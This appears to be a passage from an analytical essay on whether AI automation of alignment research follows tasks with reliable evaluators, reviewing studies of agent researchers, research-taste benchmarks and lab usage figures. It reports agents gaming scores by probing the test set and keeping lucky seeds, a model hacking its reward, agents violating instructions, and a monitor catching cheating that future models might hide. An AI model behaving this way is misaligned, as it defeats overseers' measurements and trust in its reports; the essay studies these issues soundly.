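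Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller steps. It scored 0.68, about three times the human result. A more elaborate method scored 0.93. It looked for a pattern inside the strong model that separates right answers from wrong ones without any labels, and relied more on examples where that pattern agreed with the weak model. The agents also succeeded in several directions the researchers had expected to fail.

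The human baseline of 0.23 came from two researchers who each worked eight hours a day for a week. Their 112 hours were about a seventh of the agents' total, and they tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. With as much time and freedom as the agents, the researchers might have scored well above 0.23.

The 0.97 is also less reliable than it looks, because the agents could ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially let the agents practice on the test set. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the PGR rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the ones they detected, and found that limiting submissions helped only when they allowed about ten across hundreds of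 hours.

The transfer tests are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports what happened when two methods that agents had found on the chat task were applied to judging mathematical answers and computer code, with only the settings changed. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the human baseline was about half that. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but hurt performance on code, where the strong model had much less prior knowledge.

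In a trial on Anthropic's own model, Claude Sonnet 4, the agents' method improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect their way of reading the large model's preferences was too crude. Other methods might still transfer, but this is the only production-scale test they report, so there is no evidence yet that the 0.97 result helps with the models people use.

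Humans supplied the problem, the models, the datasets, the score and the nine starting directions. When the researchers left out the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation".

PGR also can't be computed for the real problem, because both the result and the ceiling depend on correct answers. The researchers had these answers and hid them from the agents, but people supervising a model smarter than themselves won't have them. They will have to pick a method that worked on practice problems and trust it to work on theirs. As in competition mathematics, the evaluator is available only during practice.

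### Ten known failures, scored by benchmark

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a larger set of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They picked ten kinds of misbehavior that already had public benchmarks and asked agents to train them out of small open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind.

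The agents began with a shared survey of published methods. In each round, an agent proposed a method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result. A monitoring model read the code to check that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. The rounds continued until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

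For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the method covered:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This measure has the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score instead of the best the model could do with correct labels, so the 0.97 in April and the 96% in August aren't directly comparable. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on three benchmarks and none on a fourth therefore scores zero, although its arithmetic mean is 60%. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

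| Failure | Unwanted behavior | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Human ideas tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | States what it privately knows is false, under pressure | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 7 |
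| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | None |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | None |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | None |
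| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 4 |

For all ten failures, models trained with the agents' best methods also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The most convincing check used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates adversarial conversations to provoke bad behavior. The researchers hadn't used Petri to choose among methods, and the trained models did better on it for almost every failure. When agents had only one benchmark to optimize, their gains didn't generalize.

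### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven failures. The team implemented every idea, trained the target model with it on three random seeds and scored it the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

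Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison because the people submitted their ideas once and could not revise them. The agents had roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and could see what had gone wrong each time. This is a big advantage because the score is a geometric mean, so an idea that fixes three benchmarks and misses the fourth scores zero. An agent can look at that result and repair the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

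The best of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores typically varied by 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. Anthropic's summary makes another uneven comparison for deception, between the 85% that the agents' best methods averaged over several runs and the 20% that the human ideas averaged. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

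The team also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But both groups of agents read the same survey of human research, and people had chosen the failures and benchmarks in every run, so the result shows only that one more human idea at the start adds little.

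Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and checked it for cheating, a weakness in the monitoring that Bowkis and colleagues would recognize. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because this model still tends to reveal its misbehavior in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

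In a last experiment, closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full process. This is much better than the April trial on Sonnet 4, although the tasks differed. However, the agent was optimizing the Petri audit score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the researchers looked only at the ten failures. They rejected any dataset that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way of getting a misleadingly good score. They didn't test whether the improvement survives further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

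In one version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". A version with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), attributes this decision to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The second wording is more accurate, because people designed the benchmarks and some of the benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

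### Which parts of alignment the forecast puts last

These experiments support the forecast for individual tasks, but they are evidence against any version in which all alignment research automates last, because agents have already done well on alignment problems with usable scores.

The everyday work of alignment teams shows a similar split. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* reports that during 2025 Claude came to write almost all the research code at Anthropic and could run standard training and evaluation jobs mostly on its own. Both tasks are fairly easy to check. Claude also did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what models said and did in tests. This task has no exact score, so its automation is slight evidence against the forecast, though a person can check a sample of the readings.

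Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the work left to humans is turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which directions matter. He says AI can suggest ways to make a concern precise but can't yet judge whether a suggestion captures the right concern. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months. METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, which is consistent with this view.

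Designing evaluations has an unusual place in the order of automation because it determines which other tasks get a score. Once someone builds a good benchmark for deception, agents can work on deception at about $4 an hour, the cost Chen and colleagues report, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Tasks can also become testable without anyone trying to build a benchmark. Carlsmith points out that deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, was once mostly theoretical, and that researchers can now study parts of it in real models.

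By this reasoning, the last tasks to be automated should be judging what an experiment on one model implies for a more capable one, combining many pieces of evidence into an overall assessment of safety, and noticing kinds of misbehavior that nobody has yet described.

### Whether the scored tasks are the ones that matter

People who answer yes can point to the harm that known failures already cause, such as when a model leaks private information or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Training methods that reduce these failures are valuable even if we learn nothing about superintelligence from them. Wen and colleagues add that working on well-defined problems takes people's time away from vaguer ones that need human judgment more.

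Carlsmith also argues that even if the decisive questions are conceptual, agents could run enormous numbers of experiments on ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them. If so, the method that helped those physicists might also help people check other research that they can't evaluate alone. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. Anthropic similarly hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train models to evaluate work that has no score.

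The argument against relying on scored practice tasks is that a score on the practice task can't establish success on the real one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict the results of honesty tests learns about honesty only as well as the tests measure it. Someone who can't evaluate the real task also can't measure how well the skill carried over. Several proposals for overseeing AI divide a hard judgment into easier ones, but this helps only if people can combine the easier judgments, and no existing proposal handles evidence with correlated errors.

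Chen and colleagues concede that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, very rare, or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured. These failures could still become dangerous in stronger models. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test far slower than a 30-minute training run. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

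The two sides nevertheless want many of the same experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also propose using problems that only experts can grade, and research questions whose answers became known only after a model's training ended. In both cases someone knows the answer, so researchers can score an oversight method.

The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different levels of AI capability. Carlsmith wants an automated researcher as good as the best human experts, which could then help with everything harder. Experts can provide answer keys up to roughly that level. Bowkis and colleagues ask about models beyond that level, where no person has the answers and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

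## Research judgment and other work without an exact evaluator

Research judgment means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up an approach. It has no answer key, so the forecast puts it near the end of the order in which tasks will be automated, along with other work that only people can grade. Yet models have improved quickly at several tasks of this kind. The strength of this evidence against the forecast depends largely on who graded the work.

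### Anthropic's measurements of open-ended work

Anthropic tracks how often its employees' coding sessions with Claude succeed. The hardest of its four difficulty levels covers open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. A separate Claude counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

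In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

Nobody could have written down the answer to that problem in advance, but anyone could check it by seeing whether the job crashed. The forecast predicts fast progress on such problems, so if many of the other open-ended sessions were also debugging, the 76% success rate is weak evidence against the forecast. Mistakes that neither the user nor the judge notices also count as successes. Employees may learn which problems Claude handles well and give it more of those, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can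 move the rate in the short term.

Anthropic's next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgment. The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate a problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the session back before it recovered. It then showed several models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

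With 129 moments, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller than 13 points. The bigger problem is that Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had gone wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher makes 1,000 choices and 100 of them are detours. If a model improves on 64 of the detours but picks a worse step than the researcher in 90 of the other 900 cases, the researcher would do better to ignore it. Anthropic says that the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment and uses the human choice as a yardstick for comparing models.

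It is a reasonable way to compare models because every model was tested on the same moments. The weak point is the judge, which had a record of what happened after the researcher's choice but had to estimate how the model's suggestion would have gone, because nobody reran the sessions with it. A Claude judge may also rate suggestions higher when they resemble what it would have written, and newer Claude models may resemble it more closely.

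### Persuasion and office work

People were the evaluators in two other cases. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

A donation is hard to fake, so this result is more convincing than one that depends on a model's opinion. Donations also give persuasion a good numerical score, but each measurement needs a person who can be persuaded. The result is therefore evidence against a forecast based on how fast and affordable a check is, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AI needs some faithful score to improve. Models had overtaken expert persuaders while the leading models in Zhang and colleagues' corrected kernel benchmark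 still produced kernels slower than PyTorch's on average, although PyTorch's libraries are probably the harder standard to beat.

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT's FutureTech research group. The group selected tasks from the O*NET catalogue that involve text and for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. It wrote realistic examples of each task and gave them to more than 40 models. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The March 2026 results are based on more than 17,000 ratings of over 3,000 tasks.

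On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates fell only modestly with task length. A model that succeeded 60% of the time on tasks of one length succeeded about 52% of the time on tasks ten times as long. Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every length. The researchers call this pattern a "rising tide", in contrast to a "crashing wave", in which models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a particular group of tasks. If progress continues at the same pace, which they consider an optimistic assumption, they project success rates of 80% to 95% on most of these tasks by 2029.

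Hardly any of the tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied come with an automatic check, and models improved at them anyway. But the study sorted tasks by length and occupation, and a broad rise across lengths is compatible with a faster rise among tasks that are easy to check. Rating how checkable each task is and comparing the gains could test this. The ratings of the answers are also generous in one respect, because raters judge an answer soon after receiving it, so a contract clause that causes trouble two years later still counts as a success. Fewer answers met the stricter standards of average or superior quality.

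### Predicting which research ideas will work

Much of research judgment is deciding which of two ideas to test next. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill in language models, using pairs of ideas from AI conference papers. Both ideas in a pair were tried on several benchmarks in the same paper. A model read a description of each idea, with the results removed, and predicted which one won on more benchmarks.

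Ordinary GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and reasoning models did little better. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 newer pairs rose to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority view of the five experts asked about each pair.

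The system got 29 pairs right and the human experts got 22. Counting only the best expert on each topic, as identified from the same test, raises the human score to 27. The experts also spent an average of nine minutes on each prediction, while a researcher about to commit months to an idea would think for longer. In a separate trial on unpublished ideas, which the system couldn't have seen, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs. Someone flipping coins would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

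Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, did something similar with public leaderboards and a much smaller model of 8 billion weights. After training on the winners of more than 10,000 pairs, it was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. They also tried verifiable-reward training, so that the model would reason before it answered. At first it hacked the reward and wrote incomplete reasoning. Training it on worked examples beforehand fixed this, and it reached 71.35%. But leaderboard entries usually come from different papers, so differences in settings or data can decide which idea appears to win. Wen, Si and colleagues used only pairs from the same paper for this reason.

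These two studies are consistent with the forecast, even though their models learned a piece of research judgment. The researchers could train the models only because other people had already run thousands of experiments and published the results, which gave the models exact answers to practice against, as past competition problems do in mathematics.

AI safety proposals have no such record. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers which of two proposals they preferred, had them talk through disagreements, and kept only the judgments they were highly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher agrees with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Humans have an advantage when other humans define the right answer, so the result shows that models don't yet share safety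 researchers' preferences, and those preferences may be wrong.

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better direction at a *decision fork* in the logs of AI agents. At a fork, either two attempts at the same task took different directions and one ended better, or an agent abandoned a direction and later succeeded with another. Models see the log up to the fork and choose a direction, and the outcome in the logs determines the correct answer. Each model sees the two options in both orders and must be right both times, so guessing scores 25%. The 502 forks come from software engineering and AI research. Two human reviewers checked 100 of them, and when they had a clear preference they agreed with the recorded answer 98.8% of the time.

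| Study | Pairs tested | What decides the right answer | Model without special training | Model with special training | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Si and colleagues | 1,585 | Published benchmark results | 52% (GPT-4.1) | 77% | 49% (on 45 of the pairs) |
| Mule and colleagues | 869 | Leaderboard scores | 61% (GPT-5) | 77% | Not compared |
| Baig and colleagues | 92 | Preferences of safety researchers | 60% (Claude Fable 5) | Not compared | 77% (estimate) |
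| Pan and colleagues | 502 | How each direction turned out | 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 48% (small model, engineering forks only) | Not compared |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other. The most useful result for the forecast is Pan and colleagues' breakdown by time. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already in the log, but 21.0%, slightly worse than guessing, when the right choice would have become clear to a person only after substantial later work. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help. Wei predicted that tasks with slow feedback would be hard to train, and these results show a similar pattern within single projects, where models choose well only when the quality of a choice soon becomes clear.

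### Agents that choose their own experiments

The clearest negative case is a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from unpublished NeurIPS submissions so that the agents couldn't find the answers online or remember them from training. They used general-purpose agent software without tuning it to the task. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering and wrote two papers, but the researchers who had written the original submissions reviewed and rejected both. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

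Two papers are a small sample, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. The reviewers also knew their own answer to the question and may have marked down an agent that took another route. Even so, experts graded the agents on open questions with no score to improve. The forecast was that agents would fail in this situation, and they did, after the engineering had gone well. Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' full logs and found that the agents had violated instructions and kept failing in the same ways.

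*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) examined an earlier stage, when an agent decides what to try. The study gave six leading models seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass the model's own threshold, and ranked them by how much they deserved to be run. Other agents then ran all of them. The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

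The agents were worse at ranking their proposals than at writing them. Their top choice was the one the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the proposal they wrote down first did about as well, trailing their top choice by 3 percentage points, and the margin of error on that advantage ran from 8 points worse to 15 points better. All of Kanke's judges were language models, including two of the models he tested, so these results have no human baseline.

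*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers in the same fields went on to publish, and found a similar gap. The models read the literature up to 2025 and took up the same problems and kinds of methods as the researchers who published in 2026, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the published papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, which suggests that the models hadn't found good ideas that people had overlooked.

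A mismatch with human choices isn't always a mistake. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), eight models often preferred directions other than the ones a paper's authors recommended, and some of these preferences were stable. Others depended on the order of the options, which makes them hard to defend as taste.

Models improve much faster when someone else has chosen the problem and attached a score to it. *TasteVal* measures how much compute a model's experiments need to match the best human expert's score, so a model that needs half as much compute has twice the experimental taste. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency doubled about every 3 months after December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. *TasteVal* covers designing and interpreting experiments, which are parts of research judgment, but not choosing the problem.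 Fast progress on the scored part and poor results on the unscored part fit well with the forecast that tasks with evaluators automate first.

### Skill that carries over

A model can get better at work that has no exact evaluator by drawing on what it learned from human writing and from practice on checkable problems. Anthropic argues that models may acquire research taste as they acquired other abilities they once lacked, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

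The idea-prediction studies show how incomplete this transfer can be. GPT-4.1 had presumably read much of the AI literature, but it predicted results at about chance until Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on outcomes. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0% to 53.7%, so general ability mattered too. Pan and colleagues compared 11 models' choices at forks with their scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark scores account for about 39% of the differences between models in their choices at forks. The four models with the highest scores were within 4 points of each other on programming but almost 11 points apart on the forks. A developer who trained only on checkable coding tasks would get some judgment along with the coding skill, but couldn't predict how much. Chan and colleagues say that it is still an open question how widely training on checkable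 feedback generalizes, and that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate.

### Learned judges and rubrics

A developer who doesn't want to rely on transfer can have a model grade the work. A single verdict on whether a memo is good tends to be noisy, so developers often use a *rubric*, a checklist written for one request. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, from the venture capital firm Wing, describes how developers train models with rubrics. Someone, usually with help from experts, lists what a good answer should contain or avoid. A judge model checks each item, and the resulting score becomes the reward.

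Suppose the task is to summarize an experiment, and the rubric has four items: the summary reports the main result with its uncertainty, names the baseline, mentions the runs that failed, and claims nothing that the data don't support. Four attempts satisfy three, two, two and one items, so they get rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, with an average of 0.5. In the policy-gradient formula from ordinary verifiable-reward training, the best attempt gets a multiplier of +0.25, the worst gets −0.25, and the other two get zero. The model becomes a little more likely to write summaries like the best one. Unlike a plain pass or fail, a rubric also ranks attempts by degree, as Wei's list requires.

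According to Wing, the data company Scale AI reported that rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, by up to 31% relative to plain scoring by a judge. That figure is a maximum and a relative gain, so a rise from 40 to 52 points would count as 30%. HealthBench also grades answers with checklists, so it probably favors a model trained to satisfy them. A summary can meet all four items in the example and still miss a strange result that a good researcher would have followed up.

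Pan and colleagues trained a learned judge of decisions on real outcomes, and their account is detailed enough to follow step by step.

1. They took the 390 software-engineering forks, for which they already knew which direction had turned out better, and split them into two halves with no tasks in common.
2. They used two copies of one model with 27 billion weights. The *teacher* saw the fork and a short description of the better direction, and wrote out its reasoning toward that choice.
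3. The *student* saw only what a model in the test would see, which was the task, the log up to the fork and the two options in shuffled order.
4. They adjusted the student so that its probabilities for each piece of text came close to the teacher's, through the reasoning and the final choice.
5. They tested the student on the half that it hadn't trained on.

A simpler method would be to train on the right answers alone, but the researchers expected a model to memorize them, since each fork supplies only one yes-or-no answer. The teacher's reasoning gives the student much more to learn from. Wen, Si and colleagues, however, had found that training with written reasoning left their model near chance, while training on answers alone took it to 77%. They suspected that GPT-4.1's reasoning was poor because it could hardly predict the outcomes. A teacher that is given the outcome avoids that problem.

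Accuracy on the unseen half rose from 30.0% to 47.9%, still below GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.9% on the same questions. Pan and colleagues then turned the student's choices into written advice for a separate agent working on 41 programming tasks that the student hadn't trained on. The agent completed 14.6% of them without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice and 39.0% when every piece of advice was correct.

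The gain in completed tasks is large, but the notes contained more than the student's judgment. The decision points came from earlier runs of the same tasks, so each note also told the agent where an important decision lay and what the two options were. On a new research project, nobody has that information. If the agent had also been tested with notes that chose between the options at random, the difference in completed tasks would show how much the student's judgment contributed.

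Learned judges without outcomes to train on have a worse record. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell sound proposals from unsound ones, using 1,099 machine-learning proposals and human reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke summarizes the finding as a strong bias toward approval. In his own study, judges tended to favor whichever experiment was listed first, and they agreed more with agents from the same company. Training a research agent on such a judge's approval would probably make its proposals sound more reasonable, but not necessarily make them better.

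Human judges make related mistakes. Kanke recounts an earlier study in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried out the ideas.

### Splitting judgment into parts that can be checked

A rubric splits one judgment into several smaller ones, but a model still makes each of them. Sometimes a program can check part of the judgment. An agent can't prove that an experiment is worth running, but it can register a prediction beforehand, and a program can check whether the prediction came true. Kanke built his study on such *registered events*. For example, an agent might predict that one method will beat another by at least 5 percentage points.

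His results show how much such a check leaves out. In half of the sound experiments whose event did not occur, reviewers still found the evidence informative, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. In a fifth of the sound experiments whose event did occur, they found the evidence inconclusive. Four agents tested the hypothesis that a model's own errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size, and all four results supported it. The three agents that had set the threshold at 5 points passed, but the one that had set it at 8 failed.

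A training process that rewarded agents whenever their events occurred would teach them to set low thresholds and choose safe experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which most often proposed experiments that weren't obvious, usually set stricter tests, and their events occurred in only 25% of their sound experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 stayed closer to the paper, and their events occurred in 52%. Rewarding accurate forecasts instead wouldn't remove that incentive. Kanke measures accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An agent that sets an easy threshold and says it is almost certain to pass gets a nearly perfect score, so a safe experiment would still score better than an uncertain one. Neither reward gives an agent a reason to prefer an important question to a trivial one.

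The material that people could check is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems. Teams had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Better record-keeping would let people routinely check some of what they now take on trust, without any improvement in judgment.

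### Does a learned judge count as an evaluator?

Defenders of the forecast can reply to all these cases that a learned judge counts as an evaluator because it returns a score. On this view, if training with judges and rubrics improves models' research judgment, an evaluator came first, as forecast.

The reply works when people built the judge beforehand, measured its accuracy, and used it to train the model or search for solutions. Pan and colleagues' experiment meets these conditions because they recorded outcomes, checked them with human reviewers, and trained a student model on them, which then improved. The idea-prediction studies meet them too. These cases show that research choices with a record of outcomes can be automated before other kinds of research judgment, and the forecast explains why.

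Claude graded the sessions and next steps in Anthropic's two measurements, but grading that only measured the improvement can't have caused it. Unless Anthropic also trained its models on similar verdicts, something else caused the improvement, perhaps general ability that carried over from other training. That would be a counterexample to the claim that progress depends on having an evaluator, though the evidence would be only as reliable as Claude's grading.

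The forecast that tasks with evaluators will be automated first can't be tested if any judge counts as an evaluator. A language model can score anything, including a poem or a plan for the next decade of research, so every task would have an evaluator and no order of automation could contradict the forecast. The forecast is also untestable if people look for a task's evaluator only after the task has been automated.

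Requiring the judge to be accurate removes this excuse but creates another problem, because the judge and the worker are often the same kind of model. As models improve, they get better at doing a task and at grading it at about the same time. The forecast would then amount to little more than the claim that AI automates a task once it is good at it. Ding and colleagues avoid part of this problem by ranking checks by the kind of evidence they rely on. Formal proof checkers rank highest, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. A model's opinion is in the lowest group, along with human judgment and other weak signals. On this ranking, a learned judge counts as an evaluator, but a poor one until someone has compared its verdicts with real outcomes.

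A version of the forecast that could fail would say that, among research tasks of similar length, those with a more accurate and less expensive check on a given date will reach each automation level sooner. To test it, someone would have to do the following before seeing the results:

1. List the tasks and choose the date.
2. For each task, find the best check that exists on that date, and record what it costs, how long it takes and how often it agrees with later outcomes. Where no outcomes exist, use experts who don't know whether a human or an AI did the work.
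3. Freeze any learned judge at that date. If someone builds a better one later, record when, and don't use it to explain automation that came earlier.
4. Record the rival predictors as well, such as how much of the task is implementation and how many examples of it exist in training data.
5. Have outsiders rate each task's automation level at regular intervals.

The next step is to compare every pair of tasks in which one had a clearly better check. If the better-checked task was automated first in only about half of the pairs, the quality of the check did not predict the order. If it was automated first in most of them, but the share of each task that was implementation predicted the order just as well, the forecast would be true without its explanation being right.

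The test has to cover AL4, where the link should be weaker, as well as AL5. Most of the troubling cases are at AL4, since Anthropic's researchers remained in the sessions that Claude judged. Few tasks are near AL5, so a forecast about that level alone could go untested for years. The hypothesis would be damaged if choosing the next experiment reached AL4 across the industry before compiler tuning did, while the best judges of research proposals still agreed with experts only about as often as Claude Fable 5 does on Baig and colleagues' pairs. The order could not then be explained by a good judge having come first.

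## What records from inside the laboratories show about the order

The best test of the forecast would be one company's history of its research tasks, recording how good the check for each task was before AI took it over. No company has published one, but since September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures on what AI does in their research. OpenAI sorts its figures by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and Anthropic uses Epoch's automation levels.

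### The task list and its ratings

The six phases in Epoch AI's list are:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users
- Analyze: experiments, models and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

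Each phase is divided into subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. The Run phase, for example, has three subcategories: monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and keeping the service for users fast and reliable.

Epoch's researchers split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also drew finer distinctions around decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a new method for the later stages of training. This makes the list convenient for studying the order of automation, but the researchers' expectations about that order shaped it. Their automation ratings have a similar weakness, because a rater who believes that verifiable tasks go first may rate them higher without noticing. Agreement between these ratings and the forecast would therefore be weak evidence. Measured success rates on the same kinds of task are a better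 test, and OpenAI has published some.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the list covers decisions such as which experiment to run next but leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Epoch's researchers add that some tasks may disappear before AI learns to do them well. For example, AI systems that have other ways to communicate may never need to write a memo about their findings.

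### What OpenAI's agents spend their time on

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) classifies the text that coding agents wrote for the company's research staff. In January most of it was research and infrastructure code. By August the agents were writing more in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the total.

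That fraction is a poor measure of who does the planning. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while a change to a training system can take thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made half the plans. OpenAI's description of its own practice is better evidence. The company says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

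In mid-August, the research organization ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June, agents ran for less time than people worked. The ratio measures running time, not results. If an agent that watches a training run overnight counts as running, it adds a full workday or more while making only a few decisions.

Demand for human help may be more informative, because it doesn't depend on an AI's grading. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. Researchers seem to have found the agents good enough at troubleshooting to stop asking colleagues. Fixes for these problems are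 fairly easy to check, as with the crash that Claude traced at Anthropic.

In the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure doesn't distinguish between a researcher who supplied a missing password and one who fixed a failing approach.

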